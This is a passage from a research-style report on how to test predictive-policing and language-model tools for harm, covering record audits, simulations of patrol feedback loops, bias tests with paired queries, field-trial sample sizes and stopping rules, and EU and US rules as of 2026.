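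False details from a language model can end up in police intelligence. Some of the intelligence behind a 2025 decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match was wrong. Calder and colleagues quote a letter in which the chief constable of West Midlands Police traced an error about an earlier match to Microsoft's Copilot. The force had previously believed the information came from a Google search.

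People become more careful when they learn that a model has been wrong, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). With that feedback, a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer and 21% of the time when they had been very confident. Without feedback, models changed people's answers 89% of the time when they were unsure and 44% when they were confident.

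Patrol officers get little useful feedback because most of their visits turn up no crime. An officer who finds nothing cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong, the patrol prevented a crime, or nothing was likely to happen that day anyway.

Other evidence suggests that people do not always rely on algorithmic advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases, and reports that officials often override such advice. But overriding it does not always make decisions fairer. In one study cited in the review, race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

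### Enforcement without victims' reports

Police can compare a burglary forecast with the burglaries that victims report, including those in places officers did not visit. Immigration enforcement has no equivalent check, because no victim reports a person's immigration status. Its records come from government files, past arrests, officers' encounters and tips. Drug enforcement also lacks victim reports, and the risk of feedback is greatest there.

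Officers using a map like ELITE find out whether someone lives at the addresses they visit, but learn nothing about the ones they skip. Commanders could mistake many arrests in areas with dense pins for proof that the map is accurate, even if most of the pins are wrong.

The feedback loop may work differently than in the urn model. An arrest should remove a person's pin from the map, which gives officers less reason to return to the area. But if officers also question neighbours and relatives and record their details, a visit could add more pins than it removes.

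Studies of displacement are also a poor guide here, because they measured only crime. People who fear deportation might move home, miss work or stop calling the police. Crime counts would not show the moves or missed work, and fewer calls to the police could make an area look safer than it is.

### The case for language models

The strongest argument for language models is that they can use evidence the older forecasts ignored, such as the text of a report or a description of a place. So far the gains for crime prediction are small and uneven. When Guo and colleagues added data on where people travel to the prompts, all three models' crime estimates improved slightly in Boston and worsened slightly in New York. In a separate test with a smaller model trained on recorded crime, adding the travel data raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.69. Additional evidence may help more when a model also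 learns from local records.

Explanations can help people as well as mislead them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI help. Those who saw explanations written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%) but still missed over half.

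Readers can check the reasoning on an LSAT question from the question alone, but they need outside information to check a claim about a neighbourhood. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that linked to specific, recent incident reports would be easier to check than a paragraph about unemployment and transient residents.

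Language models could also warn police when the data are too weak. ETAS cannot do this, and fills its 20 boxes even when the records contain little evidence. In the Allentown simulation, GPT-6 Sol generally distinguished evidence that someone was near a crime from evidence that they took part. Fifteen of the 16 models also got full marks on a task based on swatting, a hoax call meant to send armed police to someone's address. The task required checking the caller's account against other records, which could be valuable in a dispatch centre.

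Declining to answer is useful only when the answer would have been wrong. GPT-6 Luna declined 22 of the 32 tasks in the full benchmark and averaged 0.47 out of 1 on the other ten. GPT-6 Sol declined 13 and averaged 0.93 on the rest, but one of the tasks it declined was identifying someone's home, which most models did correctly.

Researchers can also use language models to audit the records themselves. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of charging decisions in which prosecutors do not see a suspect's race, includes a prompt for predicting race from the addresses in a police report. If a model can do this, the addresses reveal race even with every explicit mention of it removed.

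The evidence is better for using language models to check records and point out gaps than for using them to choose patrol areas. None of these studies compared a language model's choice of patrol areas with a simple count of the past year's crimes.

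## Which tests can show harm before any officer is sent?

A police force can find several kinds of harm without changing any patrols. Most of them can be found with five tests, which are an audit of the records, a comparison with a count map, a silent test, a simulation and, for tools that use a language model, a set of paired queries. The order matters because the simulation needs figures from the audit, and a silent test lasting months is not worth running on a tool that cannot beat a count map. Before it starts, the force should also publish the results that would end the project, because the thresholds are matters of judgement and are easy to loosen after a bad result.

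### Audit the records

The auditor first finds out who reported or discovered the crimes in each kind of record the tool will use. On average, about 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*. These averages don't reflect crimes such as drug possession, which officers mostly discover themselves, so the auditor needs separate figures for each type of crime and each area. The larger the share that officers discover, the greater the risk of a feedback loop.

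The auditor then needs a survey to compare how often victims report crime in different areas. The American national survey found that victims reported 63% of robberies and 38% of simple assaults, but Akpinar and colleagues note that it publishes no rates for individual cities or neighbourhoods. A city would therefore have to run its own large survey. Telling a 50% reporting rate from a 40% rate requires nearly 400 victims in each area. If one resident in eight had recently been a victim, the city would need about 3,000 interviews per area. Bogotá's survey reached only about 65 victims per district on average, so chance may explain some of the differences between its districts.

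A cheaper check can help decide where to survey first. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* divides Mexico City into 1,058 areas and uses 1.8 million crime records to find areas with similar patterns by hour, weekday and type of crime. It then flags the areas whose records differ most from those of their closest matches. The ranking of areas by this difference barely changed when the researchers used more or fewer matches. But if all the areas in a matched group underreport crime, none will stand out.

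Reporting rates also change over time. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report crime depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they saw them as effective. A police scandal could therefore change reporting rates and make an earlier audit out of date.

Finally, auditors look for misconduct that affected the records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine, the predictive systems had access to records from the period of misconduct. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

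Richardson and colleagues' examples show that excluding arrests from the data is not enough. In New York, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015. The researchers found no evidence that vendors independently checked the records they received.

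An overlap in dates shows a risk that bad records changed a forecast, but doesn't prove they did. Akpinar and colleagues also point out that the three detailed case studies mostly concern systems that score people. Still, an auditor can repeat the method cheaply, using court rulings and official investigations.

The project should stop if officers' own discoveries supply much of the data for any crime the tool forecasts and the developer cannot remove those records. It should also stop if officials have found falsified records of those crimes in the years the tool would use. Richardson and colleagues would go further, because they see known bad records as a sign that the rest may be unreliable too. If an audit turns up no official finding of falsification, that may only mean that nobody has investigated.

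### Compare the tool with a count map

The next test is whether the tool predicts crime better than a map of the past year's crimes. The force runs both methods day by day on a year of records that the developer has not used, with the same number of boxes and the same shifts for each. If the tool contains a language model, the test crimes should have happened after the model's training data ends, because that data could otherwise include reports of them.

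Comparing a tool with a map of past crimes can expose one that sends officers into people's streets for no gain in accuracy. In Pittsburgh, a one-year count of crimes beat nine other methods, so a reasonable rule would end the project unless the tool correctly predicts at least 10% more crimes than the map. A police force that rejects the tool still has the map, which costs little and which residents can check.

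The comparison doesn't measure fairness, because any flaws in the records affect both methods. Past patrols may also have prevented crime in well-known hot spots, making those places look less risky than they are.

### Run it silently and record who lives in the boxes

The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles are the model for testing before any officer is sent, but they measured only accuracy. The force should also record every predicted box, who lives there and what kind of place it is. The kind of place matters because a box on a shopping centre car park mostly affects visitors rather than residents.

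A simple measure of a group's exposure is the average number of boxes in its members' areas:

exposure of group g = Σ (boxes in area i × members of g in area i) / all members of g

Suppose two areas have 10,000 residents each. The first is 80% Black and 20% white and gets 30 boxes a week. The second is 20% Black and 80% white and gets 10. Black residents then have an average of 26 boxes a week in their area, and white residents have 14. The force should calculate these averages for its current patrol plan and for the count map too, and compare all of them with reported crime.

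The tool should go no further if it widens the gap between groups without catching more crime than the current plan. If it catches more crime but widens the gap, statistics cannot determine whether the trade-off is acceptable. Residents and elected officials should agree on a limit before they see the results.

Silent tests need to run longer than the early ones did. Suppose the tool correctly predicts the locations of 10% of crimes and the map 8%. If the force scored the methods on different days, as the researchers did in Los Angeles, it would need about 3,200 crimes for each method to detect the difference. At the Southwest division's rate of eight crimes a day, testing both would take about 800 days. Scoring both methods on the same days would cut this to about 200 days, if the map also predicted half of the crimes that the tool did.

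Since the tool does not direct any patrols, a silent test cannot reveal a feedback loop. It also cannot count crimes that nobody reported.

### Simulate the loop with known crime

A closed-loop simulation can show both, because its designers set the true amount of crime. Each forecast directs simulated patrols, the patrols change the records, and the records feed the next forecast. The Oakland and Baltimore studies are the models for this test, but the true amount of crime was uncertain in both. The Oakland researchers estimated drug use from a health survey, and the Baltimore researchers treated police records as complete. The small version below starts from known rates.

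| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| True crime | On average 6 crimes a day in area A and 4 in area B |
| Patrols | 10 a day, starting with 6 in A and 4 in B |
| Reporting | Residents report 40% of crimes in each area |
| Detection | Each patrol finds 2% of the unreported crimes in its area |
| Forecast | Each quarter, patrols follow the previous quarter's recorded crimes, in proportion |
| Length | 12 quarters, repeated 1,000 times |
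| Failure | In the last quarter, A's average share of patrols is more than 5 percentage points from its 60% share of crime |

In the first quarter, residents of A report 2.4 of the 6 daily crimes. Six patrols find 12% of the other 3.6, or 0.43, which makes 2.83 recorded crimes a day. The same calculation gives 1.79 for B. A therefore has 61.2% of the recorded crimes, so each patrol in the next quarter has a 61.2% chance of going there.

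The results below are expected values, calculated without random variation. The fourth column shows what would happen if the forecast used only residents' reports.

| Case | Reporting rate in A / B | A's final share of patrols | Using reports only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reporting | 40% / 40% | 61.4% | 60.0% | Pass |
| Few reports | 10% / 10% | 67.9% | 60.0% | Fail |
| No reports, as with most drug possession | 0% / 0% | 99.2% | No records | Fail |
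| More reporting in A | 50% / 30% | 71.6% | 71.4% | Fail |
| More reporting in B | 30% / 50% | 50.3% | 47.4% | Fail |

The fourth column helps identify the cause. When there are few reports, the officers' discoveries cause all of the drift. Leaving out those discoveries would fix the problem. The correction by Ensign and colleagues might also fix it, by giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas and counting every resident's report in full. When reporting is uneven, nearly all of the error comes from the reports, and better software cannot remove it. Reporting rates of 50% and 40% are enough to fail the test.

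Repeating the simulation matters because each quarter has only about 420 recorded crimes. Chance alone would typically move A's share by two or three points, so a single run could pass or fail by luck.

To test a real tool, the force would replace the forecast rule with the tool and use many more areas. A relative limit then makes more sense, such as 15% above or below each area's share of crime, because an error of five percentage points would exceed the entire share of an area with 3% of the city's crime. Many tools pick only the highest-ranked places, so they will never match patrols to crime in proportion. A fair test compares their picks with the places where true crime is highest, as Akpinar and colleagues did to measure the errors in Bogotá.

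The tool should fail the test if it breaches the limit at reporting rates that the audit found or could not rule out. The force should also run its current patrol plan through the simulation, since that plan probably relies on the same records and may fail too.

### Search many settings

Nobody knows the exact detection rate, so passing the test at 2% does not mean much by itself. Evaluators can instead run the simulation across the whole range of plausible settings, as She, Biswas and colleagues did in *FairSense* (2025). Their method repeats the simulation at each setting until the average result is stable, then uses regression to find which settings matter most.

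To study predictive policing, researchers adapted the Bogotá simulation and tested 105 combinations of three settings: the share of crimes patrols discovered in hot spots (80% to 100%), the share they discovered elsewhere (20% to 50%), and the size of the area a hot spot's patrols affected (three sizes). The unfairness score measured how much districts differed in the number of hot spots the software gave them relative to the number they should have had. On average, the score rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation, and in about 22% of the combinations it rose by more than 25 percentage points.

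The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results, and the rate inside them about 5%. Results were fairer when patrols found more crime outside the hot spots. This gap probably comes partly from the ranges She and colleagues chose, since the rate outside hot spots could more than double while the rate inside could rise by only a quarter. Discovery rates of 80% or more are far too high for crimes like burglary. She and colleagues did not check the simulation against real policing, so a force should use the study's method but measure its own detection rates.

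The method also saves computing time. Running all 105 combinations took about 119 hours. Running 35 that included every pair of values took about 40 hours and identified the same influential settings. The two-area example has at least four uncertain quantities: the two reporting rates, the chance that a patrol finds a crime and the number of crimes a patrol prevents. With five values for each, 25 well-chosen combinations out of 625 would include every pair.

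The detection rate may depend on the forecast. Semsar and colleagues point out that officers tend to be more alert in places the software has flagged, so a thorough search would include a higher detection rate there. If the tool fails only when detection is high, the force should find out how much its patrols detect before going further.

### Test a language model with paired queries

A language model needs an extra test because its training text gives it associations that no police record contains. This test follows the neighbourhood-rating study by Nguyen and Lin. Each pair of queries differs in one respect, so any difference in the answers must come from that change or from random variation. Repeating the same query several times shows how large the random variation is.

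The tester asks the model to rate each place by name and then by coordinates alone. If using the name lowers ratings more for Black or Hispanic areas than for others, the model may be relying on reputation.

**Crime-matched areas.** Some of that drop may reflect real crime, so the tester also compares areas with similar crime and income but different demographics. Segregation can make this impossible. Nguyen and Lin found 28 matched pairs in Los Angeles but only about eight in Chicago, too few to detect a difference. A police force in a city like Chicago could instead give the model identical crime records under different neighbourhood names. The ranking should stay the same. If it changes by more than it does when the same question is repeated, the project should stop.

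Nguyen and Lin used ten versions of their prompt, with different phrasing, rating scales and personas. Testers of a tool that picks patrol areas should reword its prompt too, and count how many of the top 20 places change. If rewording changes more places than a day of new crime reports does, the wording has too much influence for the tool to be usable.

The force should save all the queries and answers, and rerun the queries whenever the model, its instructions or the company hosting it changes. It should not use a new version until that version passes.

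Hiding a neighbourhood's name removes the information about crime along with the bias, because most of the models could barely tell neighbourhoods apart without it. GPT-4o could partly recognise places from their coordinates, and when given only coordinates, it still rated the more Hispanic areas in the Los Angeles pairs 0.34 points lower. Tips and incident reports also contain street names, schools and shops that could identify a neighbourhood. It is safer to rank places by counting crimes and limit the language model to tasks such as extracting dates and addresses, which staff can check against the original document.

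Paired queries cannot show whether a model's answers are right, because a model can be consistent and wrong. If the tool also advises officers on what to do, the force needs a separate test of that advice. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) tested three commercial models on 75 questions they wrote from Korean police manuals. Police experts and an automated judge scored the answers, using the manuals' answers as a reference. The models performed poorly, especially at giving advice based on facts. They had no access to the manuals, and the test did not cover the choice of where to patrol.

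### Which harms each test can show

| Harm | Audit | Count map | Silent test | Simulation | Paired queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified or missing records | Yes, if surveys or investigations exist | No | No | Effects only | No |
| Patrols with no gain in accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More boxes in one group's areas | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Feedback loop | Warning signs | No | No | Yes | No |
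| Bias from neighbourhood names | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Changed behaviour after an update | No | If repeated | If repeated | If repeated | Yes |
| Unequal stops, searches or force | No | No | No | No | No |
| Crime moving to nearby streets | No | No | No | No | No |
| Residents no longer calling the police | No | No | No | No | No |

No desk test can show the last three harms, because they depend on what officers do in a flagged place and how people there respond. A simulation can include burglars who move to the next street or residents who stop reporting crime, but its designers have to assume how many do. For the same reason, none of the five tests can show whether the patrols would prevent crime.

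## How should a limited field trial be designed to detect harm?

A small field trial could probably detect a sharp rise in police stops within a few months, but it would take years to detect a modest fall in crime. It should therefore be designed mainly to detect harm, with rules agreed in advance for ending it early.

### How many crimes a trial needs

Suppose a police force wants to know whether patrolling the boxes a tool flags on a map prevents 20% of the crime in them. On randomly chosen days, officers receive the boxes. On the other days, they patrol as usual while the tool records the boxes it would have sent.

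Crime counts vary by chance even when nothing has changed. If crimes occur independently of one another, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which a count expected to be 350 typically varies by about 19, its square root. The number of crimes the control days must produce is then roughly

E = 7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

where r is the crime rate on patrolled days divided by the rate on control days. The 7.85 gives the trial 80% power in a two-tailed test at the 5% level. For a 20% fall, r is 0.8 and E is about 350.

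In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 46 crimes fell inside the software's boxes over the 117 days when officers had not seen them, or 0.39 a day. At that rate, it would take about 900 days to record 350 crimes. The trial also needs an equal number of patrolled days, so it would take about five years in one division. Ten similar divisions could finish in six months, but the trial would no longer be limited. Detecting a 10% fall would take more than four times as long as detecting a 20% fall.

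### What would have helped in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia trial had the same problem. Property crime fell with marked cars, but the drop was not statistically significant. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) calculated what might have fixed this. The title refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015. The trial might have continued if the police had not had to prepare for it.

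The Philadelphia analysis covered only the three squares the software picked in each district. At least one property crime occurred there on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts, or about 15 days compared with 6. The table shows the power to detect a 60% fall like this one under different designs. The first method uses a standard formula, and the second simulates trials from the Philadelphia data.

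| Design | Power, formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run: 5 districts per group, 90 days | 14% | 25% |
| 180 days | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control districts | 24% | 36% |
| 23 districts per group | 32% | 63% |
| Squares 5 times as large | 36% | Over 99% |
| Squares 15 times as large | 85% | Over 99% |

These figures are for one-tailed tests, so a two-tailed test would have had even less power. Running the trial for longer hardly helped because the same five districts stayed in each group, so any lasting difference between the groups would remain.

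Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that researchers need larger patrol areas. Their calculation assumes that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car remains just as effective. They acknowledge that the second assumption is doubtful, though in the simulation a fivefold increase in area still gave 84% power to detect a 35% fall in crime. Larger areas would make a benefit easier to detect but could also increase the harm, because, as Taylor and Ratcliffe warn, they would bring more residents under police scrutiny.

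They did not consider randomising days within districts. If all 20 districts had switched at random between days with and without a marked car, each condition would have had 900 district-days. By a rough calculation, this design would have had about 80% power to detect a 60% fall, even with a two-tailed test, provided that one day's patrols do not affect the next day. It would still have had too little power to detect a 20% fall.

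### Days, boxes or districts

Randomising days keeps the officers and streets the same, but effects can carry over from one day to the next. Mohler and colleagues suggest either leaving an empty day after every trial day, which would double the length of the trial, or randomising weeks and ignoring the first day of each, which would lengthen it by only about a sixth.

Randomising days can show changes in stops and arrests, but not in residents' trust or their willingness to call the police, because those harms can last much longer than a day. Someone searched on Monday will probably still distrust officers on Tuesday, when the trial may have switched conditions.

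Randomising boxes means sending officers to a random selection of the places the tool picks each day and using the rest as controls. Both groups share the same weather and staffing. But if a burglar avoids a patrolled box and breaks into a house in a control box, the patrols will look more effective than they are. Officers may also drive through control boxes on their way to patrolled ones.

A buffer zone between patrolled and control boxes reduces both problems. The force could require every control box to be at least 250 metres from a patrolled one, the distance used in Bogotá, and count crime in the ring between them separately. This would leave fewer boxes to choose from, because hot spots tend to be close together, as the software's densely clustered boxes were in Southwest.

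Randomising districts is the best way to detect slow harms, but it needs many districts, though matching them first helps. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues ranked districts by income, house values, share of white residents and seriousness of crime, then divided them into groups of four similar districts and assigned one from each group to each condition. Matching on race is especially important in a trial of harm, because otherwise differences between neighbourhoods could look like effects of the tool.

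A limited trial could combine two of these methods. The force would pair similar districts, randomly assign the tool to one district in each pair, and randomise the weeks in which those districts use it. Comparing weeks would show changes in stops, and comparing paired districts would show any large change in trust.

### What the control group receives

If officers on control days receive an analyst's boxes, as in Los Angeles, the trial cannot detect harm that the analyst's and the algorithm's boxes both cause. Ordinary patrol is a better control for measuring harm, but this comparison cannot show whether the tool is worse than a simple map of past crimes.

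The safest design has three groups: ordinary patrol, boxes from a count map, and boxes from the tool, with the same number of patrol hours in each. In Southwest, this would need about 2,700 days instead of 1,800 to detect a 20% fall in crime. Officers should not be able to tell the two kinds of box apart. If a language model writes reasons for its choices, the force should either hide them or test them in a separate group, since the reasons could change how officers behave. The force should keep the same version of the model throughout the trial.

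GPS devices in police cars, which Philadelphia lacked, show how much patrol time each place received and can help explain a rise in stops. If stops and patrol time in a box both double, the extra time is probably the cause, but if only stops double, officers may be treating the people they meet differently because they are in a box.

### Stops can reveal harm sooner than crime reveals benefit

In a few small boxes, police stops are far more frequent than crimes. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Stops Conducted by the Los Angeles Police Department in 2019* analysed 712,408 stops of individuals. Officers initiated 672,569 of them, according to LAist's *Watchdog's Report Finds Racial Disparities In LAPD Traffic Stops* (2020). That is about 88 a day for each of the city's 21 police divisions. If stops were spread evenly over the land, the boxes in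 Southwest, which together covered 1.32% of the division, would have had about 1.2 stops a day. The true figure is probably higher, because boxes are in busier places.

Philadelphia's foot-patrol trial is the best guide to how large a rise might be. Temple University's *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* reports that pedestrian stops rose by 64% in the patrolled areas. The table applies the sample-size formula to Southwest's boxes. The rates for searches and complaints are invented for illustration.

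| Event in the boxes | Number per day | Change to detect | Days per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target crimes | 0.39 | 20% fall | 900 |
| Stops | 1.2 | 20% rise | 370 |
| Stops | 1.2 | 64% rise | 44 |
| Searches, if one stop in 5 leads to one | 0.23 | 64% rise | 220 |
| Complaints, if one stop in 500 leads to one | 0.002 | 100% rise | 10,000 |

A trial could detect harm from stop counts much sooner than it could detect a benefit from crime counts. This is partly because it would be looking for a bigger change in stops, but even a 20% rise in stops would take less than half as long to detect as a 20% fall in crime. Search counts might also show harm quickly enough. Complaints are probably too rare for counts to be useful, so investigators should read each one.

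These times are optimistic because stops are not independent. Officers may stop four people in one car or spend an evening on traffic enforcement. If the counts varied three times as much as the Poisson distribution implies, detecting a 64% rise would take about 130 days per group.

Racial disparities would also take longer to detect. LAist reported that officers perceived 27% of the people they stopped as Black, in a city that was 9% Black. If stops of Black people rose by 64% and other stops did not change, the trial would need about 240 days per group to detect that difference.

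In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues counted 208 arrests in the software's boxes in the Southwest division and 102 in the analyst's, over 117 days each. The same boxes had only 38 and 21 target crimes. By the formula, about 25 days with each method would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference in arrests. That difference would have been a reason to examine the arrests while the trial was still running, though it does not prove harm.

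### Outcomes to register in advance

The force should publish its list of outcomes and its method of analysis before the trial starts, because researchers who measure many outcomes can often find one that looks good.

| Outcome | Source | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stop records, checked against video | More stops per patrol hour, or a larger rise for one group |
| Searches | Stop records | More searches that find nothing |
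| Use of force | Force reports and video | Any serious incident, or a rise in minor ones |
| Arrests for minor offences | Arrest records by type of offence | A rise without more arrests for the target crimes |
| Calls to police | Call-centre logs | Fewer calls, with no fall in crime in a victim survey |
| Residents' views | Surveys before and after | Less trust, or less willingness to report crime |
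| Crime in the buffer | Crime reports | A rise compared with streets farther away |

A trial should report arrests for minor offences separately. Los Angeles officers made arrests under 520 criminal codes in 2012, and the study of the trial there did not separate those arrests by type.

A trial can practically include surveys. In another Philadelphia experiment with police tactics in hot spots, residents' opinions of the police did not improve or worsen, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes. To detect a fall in trust from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 respondents in each group, and more if neighbours tend to share opinions.

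### When to stop, and who decides

The stopping rules below are for a trial the size of Southwest's and are based on the estimates above. A force with better data should recalculate the figures.

- Compare stops after every 35 days in each group, up to three times. End the trial if stops are higher in the tool's boxes and a one-tailed test gives p < 0.05.
- Suspend the trial after any death or serious injury in a flagged box, until an outside investigator has reviewed it.
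- End the trial if searches, force or minor arrests rise significantly more for one racial group than for others.
- End it on a fixed date in any case, and do not keep using the tool while the analysis is under way.

The first check would have an 80% chance of detecting a 64% rise in stops if stops followed a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one false alarm across the three checks could be up to 15%. That risk is acceptable here because ending a harmless trial does little harm compared with continuing a harmful one.

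Early signs of a benefit should not extend the trial. Taylor and Ratcliffe imagined that promising early results might have persuaded Philadelphia's police leaders to continue. But after 35 days in Southwest, the control boxes would have had only about 14 crimes, so even a large fall could be due to chance.

Residents and officials also need to decide in advance how many extra stops they would accept for each crime prevented. Temple University researchers estimate that foot patrols in Philadelphia involved 89 additional pedestrian stops for every violent crime reduced, or about 8,000 stops for the 90 fewer crimes in the patrolled areas. Crime rose by 37 in the surrounding streets, which raises the figure to about 150 stops per crime. The researchers could not establish that the stops caused the reduction, and they advised commanders to consider other tactics if they were concerned about harming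 community relations.

Neither the vendor nor the police department should run the analysis. Several of the Los Angeles researchers had a stake in PredPol, and one of the Philadelphia researchers was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrol. A university team or public auditor would be more independent, and it should report to a board that includes residents and can end the trial.

The analysts need the original stop records, not a summary from the department. In 2021 the Los Angeles police admitted making hundreds more traffic stops in South Los Angeles than they had told reporters (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD admits it made hundreds more traffic stops in South L.A*, 2021). Officers who know about the trial may also leave stops out of the records, so analysts should check a random sample against video. Other researchers should be able to check the work. For example, the data archive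 ICPSR has an entry for the Philadelphia trial's data.

### The objection that the trial imposes the harm

A trial designed to detect harm exposes people to that harm, and unlike patients in a drug trial, residents of a flagged block cannot opt out. The burden would probably fall mostly on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods, which PredPol tended to flag.

At the National Academies workshop, Jerry Ratcliffe said that "the comparison point is not no policing". Police have always decided where to send officers, and a sergeant's hunches can be biased and are harder to inspect than software. Ratcliffe also stressed the harm of doing nothing. More than 90% of shooting victims in Philadelphia were not white, and over half were shot within two blocks of home. Taylor and Ratcliffe add that adopting police tactics without good evidence is also dangerous.

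The first reply holds only if the trial redirects patrols that would have happened anyway. A dedicated car that spends eight hours in three squares adds policing for the people who live there. The argument about shootings is weak for a tool that forecasts car theft, and Philadelphia's trial found no reduction in violent crime.

A trial with stopping rules would do much less harm than adopting the tool without a trial. If the tool raises stops by 64%, officers in a one-division trial would make about 26 extra stops by the first check. If Los Angeles had introduced the tool in all 21 divisions, with boxes like Southwest's, officers would have made about 5,700 extra stops in a year, and there would have been no control group to reveal them.

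That defence assumes the city would otherwise adopt the tool. If the city could decline it, the 26 stops need a better justification, such as a real prospect of preventing serious crime. A tool that has failed the desk tests does not offer that prospect. A trial is also unjustified if police leaders will not commit to abandoning the tool when it does harm.

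## Do any rules require such tests?

As of late 2026, the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain do not explicitly require a city police force to test software that only ranks places. The strictest European rules concern predictions about people, and the American testing rules bind only federal agencies. British police mainly follow voluntary guidance. A few American cities have banned predictive policing.

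### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. One of these bans covers software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, and it took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The ban applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling people or on their personality traits and characteristics. It would almost certainly cover a tool that rated people's risk of terrorism from their age, nationality, address, car and marital status, but not software that helps an officer assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime.

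Forecasts about places fall outside the ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban began, give the example of a system that scores areas of a city from past crime rates and street maps to help police decide where to patrol. PredPol closely fits that description. The Commission reasons that such a system does not, in principle, assess any specific individual.

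The legal position changes if the software uses a place's score to judge a person. If a tool rated a man as a likely burglar partly because he lives in a prediction box, the European Commission would treat it as person-based. The ban would apply if the tool used only his profile. A language model given both crime maps and tips about named people could judge people this way without anyone intending it, so a police force would need to check what the model is given and what it writes about individuals.

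The guidelines are not binding, and no court case has tested the boundary they draw. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026).

### What the high-risk duties would add

The Act allows other sensitive uses but classes them as "high-risk". Their developers and users must manage risks, check data quality, provide human oversight and monitor the system in use. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Developers must test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

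These duties come close to requiring an audit of the records and a silent test. But none requires comparing the tool with a simple count of past crimes, so a tool could comply without being more accurate than a free map of those crimes. The rule on feedback loops may also not cover language models, because the police reports in their input can create a loop even if the model learns nothing.

These duties would probably not apply to place-based tools at all, which is the larger gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that the Act's entries on risk assessment and profiling by police "do not cover the analysis or mapping of locations or geographic areas". Their examples of excluded software include tools that forecast burglary in a neighbourhood or give neighbourhoods criminality scores, as long as the tools do not profile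 individuals.

The draft's reasoning is clearest in its example of a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings. The threat level applies to everyone in the district and singles out nobody, but police do not necessarily treat everyone in a flagged place alike. In Jabri's study, sending a box to officers seemed to change arrests of Black and white people differently, although the software had no information about either group.

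Even for tools that do count as high-risk, the duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police software, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for meeting the duties were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, with the rest still in development.

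Police forces in the EU must still obey data protection, criminal procedure and anti-discrimination law. Those laws can restrict how a force uses a forecast, but they do not set out a series of tests for it.

### The American federal memorandum

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system for harm, train staff, build in a fail-safe, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system.

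The memorandum is stricter than any rule that binds most American police, but it applies only to federal agencies, not to the city police departments and sheriffs that run most patrols.

It would also miss some federal tools that affect where officers go. The high-impact label covers only AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, and an agency could argue that a ranked list of places only suggests where to drive, while the officer decides whom to stop. Human review alone does not exempt a tool, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. That weakens DHS's argument that officers check ELITE's addresses before they act, but not its argument that the AI only standardises those addresses.

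Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in two other ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people who may interact with the AI can opt out where possible.

The pilot exemption is a poor fit for policing because a field trial is when patrols can first harm people, and residents of a flagged block cannot opt out. The exemption does not require a control group or a rule for ending the pilot early.

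The table compares the two sets of duties with the tests a careful evaluation would need.

| Test | EU high-risk duties | US federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the records | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| Comparison with a count map | No | No |
| Silent test | Testing required, method left open | Testing required, method left open |
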